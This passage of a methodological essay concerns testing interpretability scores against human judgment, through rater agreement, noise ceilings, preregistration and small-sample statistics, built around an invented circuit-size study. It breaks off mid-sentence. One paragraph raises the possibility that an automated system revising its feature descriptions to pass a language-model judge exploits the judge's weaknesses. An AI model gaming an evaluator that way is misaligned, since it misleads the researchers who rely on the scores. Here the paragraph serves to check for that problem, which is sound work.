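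Another approach is to compare two circuits with the same number of edges, one from a small model and one from a large model. If people consistently understand one model's circuits better, the same edge count does not mean the same thing in both models, and the score cannot support a comparison between them. Matched pairs cannot show whether circuit size matters within a model, because both circuits in a pair are the same size. The matched circuits may also be atypical. If circuits average 40 edges in one model and 20 in the other, pairs with 30 edges combine the first model's simpler tasks with the second model's harder ones. Comparing circuits for the same task avoids that problem. With five successful pruning runs per model, each task has 25 possible pairs, and some will be close in size.

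Researchers can also change a circuit's visible size without changing its mechanism by adding decoys, which are nodes from elsewhere in the model that are active on the task but hardly affect its output. For a side experiment, the imaginary researchers take 24 circuits from tasks the raters have not seen. Three raters see the original diagram of a circuit, and three see a version with twice as many edges, half of them inert. The groups swap roles from one circuit to the next. If the decoys lower the ratings but not the accuracy of the raters' predictions, the ratings partly reflect clutter. If they lower both, clutter does make the circuits harder to understand, and an edge count may predict understanding without measuring how complicated the mechanism is. The raters must know in advance that some parts of a diagram may do nothing. Ordinary pruned circuits can also contain such parts, since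 Gao and colleagues found that their algorithm often left in removable nodes.

Pruning can produce circuits for nonsense tasks, even for rules the model never learned, and these provide a different control. The researchers mix a few of them with real circuits of similar size. If raters find the two kinds equally clear, a neat diagram is enough to get a high rating, whether or not the full model works that way. A rater can understand a nonsense circuit perfectly, because it does follow its rule, so a high rating is not exactly wrong. The rater goes wrong by using the diagram to predict the full model, which ignores the rule. Questions about these circuits should therefore cover inputs on which the circuit and the full model disagree, and the results should stay out of the main analysis.

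### Blind ratings with one rater per item

Early blind studies of language-model features blinded raters properly but could not measure how far they agreed. In 2023, a blinded member of one research team scored features and neurons from a single-layer language model on a rubric with a maximum of 14 points. The rubric covered the annotator's confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the feature and the words the feature made more likely. The annotator judged 412 groups of examples from across the activation ranges of 162 features and neurons in total. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

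A gap that wide is unlikely to come from one person's taste. But the annotator knew what the team hoped to find, and a neuron that responds to unrelated pieces of text is easy to recognise as a neuron. A difference of one or two points would have required a second, less involved rater.

The 2024 comparison of SAE types used more people, but each of its 342 features still had only one rater. The raters first wrote an explanation of the feature if they could find one, then chose "yes", "maybe" or "no" for whether it was interpretable. With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, the new type of SAE averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that the new SAE's features were at least comparable.

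The analysis dealt well with differences in strictness by comparing features of the two types that the same person had judged, from the same model, layer and site. A harsh rater was therefore equally harsh on both types. But no two people judged the same feature, so the analysis could not separate differences between features from disagreement between raters in the remaining variation. If raters disagreed often, the study could have missed a real difference between the types.

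### Percentages, kappa and intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of agreement between raters is the percentage of items on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. If two raters each pick 90% of circuits at random and call them clear, they will agree on 82% of circuits on average, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e),

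where *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. The two random raters have a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. In its quadratic form, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so a four-point disagreement costs 16 times as much as a one-point one.

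The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. For a single rater it is

ICC = *V*_c / (*V*_c + *V*_r + *V*_e),

where *V*_c is the variance between circuits, *V*_r the variance in raters' strictness and *V*_e everything else. This version measures absolute agreement. Leaving out *V*_r gives the consistency version, which ignores strictness.

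These measures can differ greatly on the same data. For example, one rater might give four circuits scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, while another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
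| Spearman (rank) correlation | 1.00 |

The right measure of agreement depends on how the study uses the ratings. In the invented study, every rater judges every circuit, so a strict rater lowers all the averages equally and the researchers need only consistency. If each rater judged different circuits, a circuit could get a low rating just because its rater was strict, and the researchers would need absolute agreement.

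Averaging several raters improves reliability, because *V*_r and *V*_e are then divided by the number of raters. With invented variances of 1.0 between circuits, 0.3 between raters and 0.7 for the rest, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.50 for one rater and 0.86 for the average of six. The researchers should report the ICC for each model separately, because the pooled ICC can be high when raters find one model much clearer than another, even if they cannot agree on the order of the circuits within either. Low reliability also limits how strongly even a perfect interpretability score could correlate with the ratings.

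### Two blinded researchers and 40 features

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports measures of rater agreement for a blind study. Its automated system describes what text activates an SAE feature, which words become more likely when researchers amplify the feature, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to text about tourism and makes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai more likely. A language model then scores the description of the connection from 1 to 5, and the human study tested this score.

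Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the accounts of 40 features on a five-point scale. Neither could see the automatic scores or the other's ratings. They also labelled how each feature's input related to its output: the same concept, a shift to a related concept, or no supported connection.

Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.865 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.841. The two figures are close, so the raters ranked the features similarly and used the scale in much the same way. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as a pass, they agreed on 92.5% of the features, with a kappa of 0.826.

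The raters agreed less about the relation labels, on 70.0% of features, with a kappa of 0.576. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 29%. If both raters had used the three labels in the same proportions, chance agreement could not have been below 33%, so they must have set different boundaries between the labels. This weakens another of the paper's findings, that 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions have different input and output meanings, because it relies on the same labels.

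The choice of features also affected the agreement figures. Liu and colleagues selected the 40 features to cover different layers, different combinations of passed and failed tests, and low, middle and high automatic scores. This is a good way to test a score over its whole range. Across all 250 features, however, the average score was 4.0 and 80% passed every test, so the sample probably contained more poor accounts than a random draw would have. Good and poor accounts are easy to tell apart, so a mix of the two raises agreement between the raters and between people and the score. Two raters judging 40 random features might well have agreed less.

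Neither rater could see the scores or the other rater's answers. Liu and colleagues do not describe hiding the layer or the purpose of the study, and a specialist could probably guess the purpose. Knowing either would matter more in a comparison of layers or models than in a test of whether the score follows people's ratings.

### How 97.3% agreement fits with a correlation of 0.74

Two measures of agreement can also seem to conflict because they compare different things. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5-mini to predict which passages would activate a feature, and compared its predictions with those of three people. Each person wrote their own descriptions of 30 features and then made 15 predictions per feature. On average, a person's predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the Pearson correlation was only 0.74.

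The percentage compares single predictions, while the correlation compares each feature's score, the share of its 15 predictions that were right. Jin and colleagues do not explain the gap, but a small range of scores could account for it. The average scores for four of their five types of SAE were between 0.91 and 0.92, so most features probably had 13 to 15 correct predictions, which leaves very little variation to correlate.

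A calculation shows how strong this effect is. An agreement of 97.3% means about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so a disagreement moves the person's score for that feature away from the model's by 1/15, or 0.067. Suppose the 12 disagreements fall on 12 different features, six in each direction. The variance of the difference between the two sets of scores is then

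*D* = (12/30) × (1/15)² ≈ 0.0018.

If both sets have the same standard deviation *σ*, their correlation is

*r* = 1 − *D* / (2*σ*²).

The correlation is 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.058, which is less than one prediction in 15. The same 12 disagreements would give a correlation of 0.96 if the standard deviation were 0.15.

The three people's results fit this explanation. They agreed with the model 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time, which means about 10, 15 and 11 disagreements, and their correlations were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86. The person with the highest correlation did not have the highest agreement. With so few disagreements, the correlation depends heavily on which features they fall on.

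Chance probably doesn't explain most of the agreement. If a third of the passages activated the feature and each rater marked about a third of them, chance agreement would be 56% and kappa would still be about 0.94. GPT-5-mini therefore seems a good substitute for human raters when predicting single activations. The evidence that it can rank features as people do is weaker, and a validation study needs that ranking.

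### Careless answers and noisy ratings

Some disagreement comes from raters who are not paying attention. Attention checks help identify them by including items that anyone who reads them will get right, such as a two-node circuit with an obvious function. Repeating a few items later in the study is also useful, especially with expert raters, because it shows how consistent each rater is, which roughly limits how reliably two raters can agree with each other.

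Researchers should set the rules for excluding answers in advance and base them only on the checks. Dropping raters because they did badly on the study's own circuits would remove the evidence that those circuits are hard. Even a proper check can bias a comparison between models. In the study of nine vision models, the quality checks removed about two fifths of the responses. If people lose interest sooner when a model's units make no sense, such checks will remove more answers for the confusing models and make those models look clearer. Reporting the number of exclusions for each model would reveal this.

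Oikarinen and colleagues asked nine crowd workers whether pictures showed a concept such as a lizard, and about 13% of the answers were wrong. This error rate is enough to ruin a result when the concept is rare. If only one of 1,000 random pictures shows a lizard, a single worker would wrongly mark about 130 others as showing one.

Taking a majority vote helps, but it ignores how rare the concept is. Bayesian aggregation takes this into account. Let *p* be the probability that the picture shows the concept before anyone has looked, *η* the error rate and *k* the number of raters out of *m* who say yes. The probability that the concept is present is then

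*P* = *p*(1 − *η*)^*k* *η*^(*m* − *k*) / [*p*(1 − *η*)^*k* *η*^(*m* − *k*) + (1 − *p*)*η*^*k* (1 − *η*)^(*m* − *k*)].

With *η* = 0.13 and *p* = 0.01, two yes votes out of two give only a 31% probability that the true answer is yes, and three out of three give 75%. If *p* is 0.5, two out of two give 98%. The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If one person mistakes a toy lizard for a real one, everyone else may too, and then extra yes votes raise the calculated probability more than they should.

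Oikarinen and colleagues tried two ways of setting *p*. Using 0.01 for every picture worked about as well as a majority vote. Using estimates from SigLIP, the image-and-text model that also helped them select pictures, gave the same accuracy with about a fifth of the ratings. Most of the reduction in ratings therefore came from SigLIP's estimates rather than from a better way of counting votes.

That knowledge can favour one side of a comparison. In their main study of five methods for describing neurons, the winning method had used SigLIP to choose its descriptions. On a vision transformer, its score rose from 0.15 to 0.24 when SigLIP also supplied the starting probabilities, the largest gain of the five. It also came first with the fixed probability, so its win did not depend on SigLIP's starting probabilities. On ResNet-50, however, the methods in second and third place swapped when the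 starting probabilities changed.

The invented study can combine ratings of a circuit's clarity in the same way, provided it starts with the same expectation for every circuit. If the researchers assumed in advance that larger circuits were less clear, they would build the hypothesis into the human criterion.

### When a language model may replace a rater

A language model can rate thousands of items at little cost. It can do some of the rating once people have judged enough items of the same kind to show that it agrees with them. If it replaced the human raters entirely, the study would only show that two automatic scores agree.

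A reasonable standard is that the model should agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Liu and colleagues' automatic score comes close. Its Spearman correlations with the two researchers were 0.809 and 0.777, compared with 0.865 between the researchers themselves. Its pass decisions matched theirs on 38 and 37 of the 40 features.

The two researchers also rated the accounts at the right time, after all revisions were finished. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and scored the accounts, and the system could revise each one up to ten times to get a passing score. Such revision can exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of improving the account. Because the researchers rated the final versions, their agreement with the score is evidence that this did not happen often.

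Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence, because they may share the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol rescore the features from the full set of 250. It agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 80.4% of the pass decisions, with a Spearman correlation of 0.649. Both figures are lower than those for the human raters, but the samples differed. Most of these accounts had already been revised until they passed, so many were probably at the pass mark, where a small difference in judgment changes the decision.

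For comparisons of model size, the errors of a substitute for human raters must also be independent of the size of the model under study. Suppose people give a small model's circuits an average of 5.0 and a large model's 4.8. A language model that ranks the circuits within each model exactly as people do, but scores the large model's circuits 0.4 points too high, will give averages of 5.0 and 5.2. Its within-model rank correlations with people would be perfect, but it would wrongly place the large model's circuits above the small model's. Neither of these studies of language-model judges tested for this. Liu and colleagues' main experiments used one language model, and the features in Jin and colleagues' human check came from one layer of the same model.

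In the invented study, people judge all 120 circuits. A language model could answer the same questions, and the researchers could compare its gain in accuracy with the raters' gain for each of the four models studied. If the two gains agreed in how they ranked the circuits and in their average for every model, the language model could then judge up to 160 more circuits from the 40 unused tasks, without another week of work for each rater. The researchers would report those results separately from the human ones.

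## Fixing the hypothesis and the analysis in advance

When the six raters have finished, the imaginary researchers can compare circuit size with human understanding by counting edges or nodes, using the raters' predictions or their ratings, pooling the four models or analyzing them separately, and choosing among four common versions of the correlation. These options give 32 possible results (2 × 2 × 2 × 4), and a team that hopes to validate its score will easily find reasons to prefer the strongest. Preregistration removes this choice by having researchers file a public, dated record of the hypothesis, the sample and the analysis before they see the data.

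### The plan for the invented study

The researchers file their plan after drawing the 120 circuits but before any rater has seen one. By then they know every circuit's edge count, so they include the counts in the filing, which prevents them from switching to node counts later.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Within a model, people understand circuits with more edges less well |
| Score | Number of edges left after pruning to a loss of 0.15, on a log2 scale |
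| Human criterion | Each circuit's gain in prediction accuracy, averaged over the six raters |
| Primary coefficient | Spearman correlation within each model, averaged over the four models |
| Test | The 95% interval, from resampling the 30 tasks, must lie wholly below zero |
| Exclusions | Any rater who fails more than two of twelve attention checks, and a rater's answers on any task with a circuit they recognise |
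| Sample size | 30 tasks in each of four models, six raters |
| Stopping rule | Stop when six raters have judged all 120 circuits, and calculate no correlation before then |
| Secondary tests | The between-model correlation, the clarity ratings, and the Pearson and Kendall coefficients |

The hypothesis has a direction because small circuits could turn out to be harder to read, for instance if each of their nodes did more. Without a stated direction, the researchers could present that result as proof that size and clarity are related. They decide separately which results would refute the score, and list them in the same record.

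Averaging over raters leaves one value per circuit, 120 in all. The study produces 720 combinations of rater and circuit, but these are not independent observations, because the six people who judge a circuit all respond to the same quirks. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.497 between human and model scores over 400 judgments from only 15 people. If the 400 were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.42 to 0.57. If the overlap made them worth only 100 independent judgments, the interval would widen to 0.33 to 0.63, though the correlation would still be clearly positive.

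The researchers choose the sample size to get the precision they need. With 30 circuits from one model, a correlation has to be about 0.36 or stronger to reach *p* < 0.05, where *p* is the probability of a result at least that strong if the two quantities were unrelated. If the observed correlation were −0.5, the 95% interval from one model would run from about −0.73 to −0.17. Averaging the correlations from four independent models would narrow it to between −0.63 and −0.35. The four models share their tasks, so the real interval may be wider. To account for this, the researchers resample whole tasks and keep each task's four circuits together.

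A stopping rule is necessary because researchers who test repeatedly and stop at the first significant result get too many false positives. If they test five times at equal intervals during data collection, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. If a rater drops out of the invented study, a replacement starts from the first circuit, and nobody checks the results in the meantime.

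The researchers apply Holm's correction to the secondary tests, which makes it harder for one of them to succeed by luck. They multiply the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stop at the first product above 0.05. Analyses they think of later can still go into the paper, labelled as exploratory.

### Preregistered and merely pre-specified

Many papers call a check "pre-specified", meaning only that the researchers report having chosen it beforehand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* uses the term for its quality checks. Participants had to pass at least four of six practice trials, answer all four attention checks correctly and finish within three standard deviations of the average time. These rules are sensible, but the paper cites no registration, and it applies the term only to these exclusions, not to the correlations behind its conclusions.

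*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of mechanisms in small transformers, uses "pre-registered" to describe numerical bars that the researchers set before the analysis and that their claims had to clear. They rightly argue that a claim that misses its bar has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. They credit such failures with three of the project's most useful results. Outsiders, though, need evidence that the bars were set first, and the simplest such evidence is a dated public copy.

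*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), an October preprint, describes its plan in more detail. Chen compared how well GPT-4 and Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, could use a description of a neuron to predict its activation on each token of a text. OpenAI had published GPT-4's predictions. The primary analysis covered 400 neurons from the language model GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, Chen calculated how well each model's predictions correlated with the true activations, then counted the neurons on which Jev did better. Under the plan, Chen could not exclude neurons, choose Jev's answer scale afterwards or change how the tokens were pooled. Chen also worded three possible outcomes in advance. Jev did better on 256 neurons, which matched the outcome "significantly higher".

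Chen wrote the plan after a pilot on 40 neurons, in which Jev had a small lead that could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.27). The main test's 400 neurons included those 40, so it did not use entirely new data, but the result held without them (232 of 360). Chen also gives an unusually thorough account of the deviations from the plan, a planned comparison that never took place, and the analyses added after seeing the data. However, Chen promises to release the preregistration file only on publication, so readers of the preprint can't yet compare the plan with the paper. The primary test also compared two automatic scorers and involved no human judgment.

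The closest real counterpart to the invented study comes from outside neural network research. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed people two equally good ways to pack items of different sizes into bins and asked which was easier to understand. They tested three automatic measures of a solution's complexity, which were its distance from a simple rule of thumb, the untidiness of the bins' contents, and the disorder of the display. After refining the measures with the help of an exploratory study of 73 participants, they registered their hypotheses, outcomes, predictors, sample size, exclusions and analysis on the Open Science Framework, a public archive. They then recruited 87 new people, of whom 73 remained after exclusions.

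All three measures predicted people's choices in the direction the team had registered. A difference of one standard deviation lowered the odds of choosing the more complex solution by 21% to 31%. In the exploratory data, people had answered faster when two solutions differed more on any of the three measures. In the registered study, which had new participants, this held only for the distance from the rule of thumb, so the team would have reported two relations that did not replicate if it had stopped after the first study.

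Pegler and colleagues departed from their plan in two ways. They added a variable to the analysis of response times and scaled the measures differently, and they report that neither change altered their conclusions. Researchers can make such changes to a preregistered plan as long as they disclose them.

Nobody appears to have counted how often interpretability researchers preregister. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments. They want such a system to check, among other things, whether researchers set their hypotheses in advance or afterwards, but they don't give figures for how often either happens. Public registrations of studies that test an interpretability score against human raters are hard to find, which suggests that the practice is rare.

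### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

The registered plan names one coefficient because the common ones measure different things. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, so it measures how closely one quantity rises or falls whenever the other rises, whatever the shape of the curve. Without ties it equals

*ρ* = 1 − 6*D* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

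where *n* is the number of items and *D* the sum of the squared differences between each item's two ranks. Kendall's coefficient looks at every pair of items. It is the share of pairs that both quantities put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

Suppose five circuits have 8, 16, 32, 64 and 512 edges and ratings of 6, 4, 5, 3 and 2.

| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
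| Pearson, number of edges | −0.76 |
| Pearson, log2 of the number of edges | −0.89 |
| Spearman | −0.90 |
| Kendall | −0.80 |

The largest circuit dominates the first value because it is so far from the others. Taking logarithms reduces its influence and treats each doubling as an equal step, but doesn't change Spearman's or Kendall's value. Kendall's is usually closer to zero than Spearman's for the same data, so comparing one study's Kendall with another's Spearman is misleading. Here, nine of the ten pairs follow the hypothesis and one doesn't, so Kendall's value is 10% minus 90%, or −80%.

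The invented study uses Spearman's correlation because its hypothesis is about order and because nobody knows the shape of the relation between edges and understanding. The choice between Spearman's and Pearson's correlation can change the result. In Chen's comparison, Jev led GPT-4 on Pearson's (0.197 against 0.160), but GPT-4 was slightly ahead on Spearman's (0.083 against 0.074).

### The noise ceiling

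The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that a perfect score could reach with noisy human data. To derive it, suppose that each rating is the sum of a circuit's true clarity, with variance *V*_t, and an error particular to that rater and circuit, with variance *V*_e. The reliability of a single rater is then the consistency version of the intraclass correlation,

*R*₁ = *V*_t / (*V*_t + *V*_e).

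For the average of *k* raters, whose error variance is *V*_e/*k*, it becomes

*R*_k = *V*_t / (*V*_t + *V*_e/*k*) = *kR*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With *R*₁ = 0.4, three raters have a reliability of 1.2/1.8 = 0.67 and six have 2.4/3 = 0.80.

A perfect score would equal the true clarity. Its covariance with the average rating is *V*_t, because the rating errors are unrelated to true clarity. Dividing this covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of √*R*_k, which is the ceiling.

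| Raters | Reliability of the average | Ceiling for an error-free score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The ceiling on a score's correlation with the average rating is the square root of that rating's reliability. A score can therefore correlate more strongly with the average rating than a second panel of the same size would, because the second panel would have its own errors.

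If circuit size had a correlation of −0.45 with the average rating from six raters, its correlation with true clarity would be about −0.45/0.89 = −0.50. Researchers should report both the raw and corrected correlations, since dividing by a badly estimated ceiling can produce values below −1.

*Pander Score* (2026), a study of how far language models defer to their users, shows this effect. Its AI judge had a correlation of 0.54 with individual human ratings of the same items, but 0.77 with the median rating of each item. The judge was equally good in both comparisons, and only the noise in the human ratings had changed. A single person predicting the same consensus reached 0.51. With about four ratings per item, the formula gives roughly the same rise for a single-rater reliability of one third, although it assumes means, not medians.

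The ceiling may differ between models. If raters agree less about the large model's circuits, with a single-rater reliability of 0.2, the reliability of six raters falls to 0.60 and the ceiling to 0.77. A score that works equally well in both models would then appear to work less well in the large one. The invented study therefore calculates a separate ceiling for each model.

Agreement between raters doesn't measure all the noise. The six raters answer the same twelve questions about a circuit, and if those questions happen to be easy, all six will do well. Splitting the questions in half and correlating the two halves' scores across circuits would show how much the choice of questions matters.

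Pegler and colleagues used a different kind of ceiling, based on how consistent each participant's choices were. They gave each participant three linked comparisons and checked whether someone who preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Of the 73 participants, 64 (88%) were consistent, and the team set this beside the 8% of the variation in choices that the complexity measures explained. The two figures aren't really comparable, because one is a share of people and the other a share of variance. Random answers would also be consistent 75% of the time if the three comparisons involved three solutions. The gap between 8% and 88% therefore exaggerates how much a better measure could explain.

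### Two datasets with opposite failures

If researchers preregistered only "a negative correlation", they would leave open the most important choice, which is whether to pool all the circuits. In the two invented datasets below, each pair of numbers gives a circuit's size, measured as the log2 of its edge count, and its rating. A size of 5 means 32 edges, and each increase of 1 doubles the number of edges.

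| Dataset | Model | Circuits (log2 size, rating) | Average size | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | (5, 6), (6, 5), (7, 4) | 6 | 5 |
| A | Large | (7, 6), (8, 5), (9, 4) | 8 | 5 |
| B | Small | (5, 6), (5, 4), (7, 6), (7, 4) | 6 | 5 |
| B | Large | (8, 3), (8, 1), (10, 3), (10, 1) | 9 | 2 |

In dataset A, the correlation is −1 within each model, so circuit size perfectly orders each model's circuits by how well people understand them. But the large model's circuits are four times as large on average, and people understand them just as well as the small model's. Someone who compared the two models by circuit size would wrongly conclude that the large model's circuits are harder to understand.

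In dataset B, the correlation within each model is 0, so circuit size doesn't help in choosing which of a model's circuits to read. It does rank the two models correctly, since the large model has larger circuits and lower ratings.

The pooled correlations, −0.63 in A and −0.69 in B, don't show that the score fails between models in one dataset and within models in the other.

Chen gives a formula, based on long-known results, that shows how this happens. Chen applies it to tokens grouped into texts, but it works equally well for circuits grouped into models:

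*r* = *r*_w √(1 − *η*_x²) √(1 − *η*_y²) + *r*_b *η*_x *η*_y.

Here *r*_w is the correlation after subtracting each model's averages, and *r*_b is the correlation of those averages, weighted by the number of circuits. *η*_x² is the share of the variation in size that lies between models, and *η*_y² is the same share for the ratings. In dataset A, 60% of the variation in size lies between the models, but none of the variation in ratings does. The second term is therefore zero, and the first is −1 × √0.4 × 1 = −0.63. In dataset B, the first term is zero because *r*_w is 0. The share of variation that lies between the models is 69% for both size and ratings, so the second term is −1 × 0.69 = −0.69.

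### Mixed models and resampling by model

A mixed model estimates the two relations together. It is a regression that also allows for groups in the data, here the networks and the tasks. (The word "model" has two meanings in this subsection, so the four language models are "networks" where confusion is possible.) For the circuit of task *t* in network *m*, with log2 size *x* and human criterion *y*,

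*y*_tm = *a* + *b*_W(*x*_tm − *x̄*_m) + *b*_B *x̄*_m + *u*_m + *v*_t + *e*_tm.

*x̄*_m is the average size in network *m*. The within-network slope *b*_W is the change in understanding when a circuit is twice as large as another in the same network. The between-network slope *b*_B is the change when one network's circuits are, on average, twice as large as another's. The terms *u*_m and *v*_t account for some networks and tasks being easier than others for reasons unrelated to size, and *e*_tm is the remaining error. If we ignore these extra terms, the slopes in dataset A are −1 within networks and 0 between them, and the slopes in dataset B are 0 within networks and −1 between them.

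The slopes may also vary between groups. Pegler and colleagues let sensitivity to each complexity measure differ between participants. For untidy bins, the average coefficient was −0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.36. If the sensitivities follow a bell curve, about a quarter of people leaned towards the untidier solution. An average effect across networks may likewise be real without holding for every network.

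*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) similarly accounted for differences between participants and between features when it tested an automatic alignment score against human judgment. Even with this adjustment, people preferred the matches that scored well, which makes it less likely that a few unusual people or features produced the result.

A mixed model can't add evidence that isn't in the sample. Copying every circuit in dataset B 15 times would produce 120 circuits with the same pooled correlation of −0.69. Treating them as independent would give a *p*-value far below 0.001, but the comparison would still involve only two networks.

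Resampling by network shows why four networks are too few to estimate the between-model correlation. The researchers draw four networks at random from their four, with replacement, and keep all the circuits of each one drawn. They repeat this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. About 34% of the draws contain no more than two different networks. In those draws, the correlation is computed from at most two distinct points, so it can only be 1, −1 or undefined. The resulting interval would be close to meaningless. The honest way to present the result is to plot the four points and print their values.

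Resampling tasks, as in the registered plan for the within-model correlation, gives a usable interval because there are 30 tasks. But it treats the four networks as fixed, so the result applies only to those four, and a fifth might have a different slope.

### How little a few models can prove

An exact permutation test shows how strong the evidence from a small number of models can be. If a score is unrelated to human understanding, it is equally likely to rank the models in any order. The *p*-value is the share of possible orderings that correlate with the human ranking at least as strongly as the observed one, counting both positive and negative correlations if the test is two-sided.

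| Models | Possible orderings | Two-sided *p* for a perfect match | Weakest Spearman value with *p* ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | none |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.0028 | 0.886 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.00005 | 0.738 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | less than 0.000001 | 0.648 |

With four models and no ties, even a perfect match isn't significant in a two-sided test, however many circuits and raters the study has. A one-sided test, which counts only orderings in the predicted direction, gives a perfect match a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042. This test is legitimate if the researchers registered the direction beforehand. But swapping two neighbouring models in the ranking raises the one-sided p-value to 0.17, and models with similar averages can easily swap by chance.

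Another problem with the invented study is that its four models differ in size by design. Suppose that people understand each larger model less well and that circuits grow with model size. Circuit size would then match the human ranking perfectly, but so would the number of parameters or the electricity used in training, so the ranking couldn't show that circuit size is why people understand the larger models less well. To test that, the researchers would need models of the same size with different circuit sizes, such as pairs trained with different numbers of nonzero weights.

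The between-model correlation is therefore a secondary test in the registered plan, and the researchers commit to describing it as an observation about four models.

### The six-model correlations, recomputed

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* draws several conclusions from correlations across its six vision transformers, including that its three human measures (pointing, plausibility and agreement) rank the models similarly. The paper gives a Pearson correlation for each pair of measures, with *p*-values from a formula that assumes normally distributed data. Ranking the published scores allows an exact test without that assumption.

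| Pair | Pearson | *p* in the paper | Spearman | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing and plausibility | 0.84 | 0.036 | 0.886 | 0.033 |
| Pointing and agreement | 0.82 | 0.046 | 0.829 | 0.058 |
| Plausibility and agreement | 0.80 | 0.059 | 0.657 | 0.175 |

Only the first pair's rank correlation is significant before correction, and Holm's correction for three tests raises its *p*-value to 0.10. The result also depends on a tiny difference in pointing scores, 79.7 for CLIP and 79.6 for DINOv3. If those two models swapped ranks, the first pair's correlation would fall to 0.829 (*p* = 0.058) and the second pair's would rise to 0.943 (*p* = 0.017). All three correlations are positive and fairly large, so the measures probably have something in common, but six models are too few to tell how much.

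The exact test also weakens one of the paper's robustness checks. Colin's team rescored the pointing task with a different kind of heatmap and found a Spearman correlation of 0.714 between the old and new model rankings, which the paper calls highly correlated. The published *p*-value is 0.111, and the exact test gives 0.136.

The other correlations relate the three human measures to eleven properties of the models, such as accuracy at classifying images or how confined their features are. The paper labels these as Spearman correlations, but about two thirds of the values can't be. With six models and no ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − *D*/35, where *D* is the sum of the squared rank differences and is always even. The highest possible values are therefore 1, 0.943, 0.886 and 0.829. The paper reports 0.91, 0.99 and 0.84, which look like Pearson correlations. The difference matters because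 a Pearson correlation across six points can depend heavily on one extreme model. The paper doesn't tabulate the eleven properties, so readers can't recalculate the correlations.

Testing eleven properties against three human measures gives 33 tests, including those in the appendices. Seven have published *p*-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce one or two. This excess is weaker evidence than it looks because the tests aren't independent. The three human measures rank the models similarly, so a property that matches one of them by luck will tend to match the others too. The seven results come from only three properties. Two describe how confined or grouped a feature's activity is, and the third describes how closely the models' broad categories resemble people's.

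Correcting for 33 tests requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/33, or 0.0015. The only published result that passes is the correlation of 0.99 between confined features and plausible descriptions. Its *p*-value is valid only if the data are normally distributed, and six points are too few to check that. No result could pass an exact test on ranks, since even a perfect match in ranks has *p* = 0.0028. The link between confined features and human understanding is therefore a good hypothesis to register for a new set of models, and the other six results are weaker candidates.

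With only six models, the evidence for the paper's claim that capability and interpretability are unrelated is weak. Under the usual assumptions, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to 0.81. The correlation of −0.77 between segmentation performance and plausibility has an interval from about −0.97 to 0.11, which includes both a near-perfect trade-off and no relation.

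## Deciding which disagreements refute the score

If the 95% interval for the registered primary correlation is entirely below zero, the imaginary researchers can say that circuit size and human understanding are related. They would need more evidence to say that circuit size is a good score. If the interval reaches zero or higher, that alone wouldn't show that the score is bad.

Suppose one model's 30 circuits give a correlation of −0.30. This isn't significant (*p* = 0.11), but the 95% interval runs from −0.60 to 0.07, so the true relation could be strong or absent. With 120 independent circuits, a correlation of −0.18 would be significant, although size would account for only about 3% of the variation in understanding. Significance shows only that some relation probably exists. Relying on a score requires a relation of a certain strength, which researchers have to specify beforehand.

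### A threshold and three verdicts

Psychologists call such a minimum the smallest effect size of interest. The tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains how to test for the absence of an effect by checking whether the data rule out every effect at least that large. The invented study sets its minimum at a correlation of 0.5 in the predicted direction. Circuit size should correlate negatively with understanding, but absolute values are easier to compare, so 0.45 below means −0.45.

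The choice of 0.5 has a practical meaning. If size and clarity both follow bell curves, the probability that the smaller of two random circuits is also the clearer one is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π,

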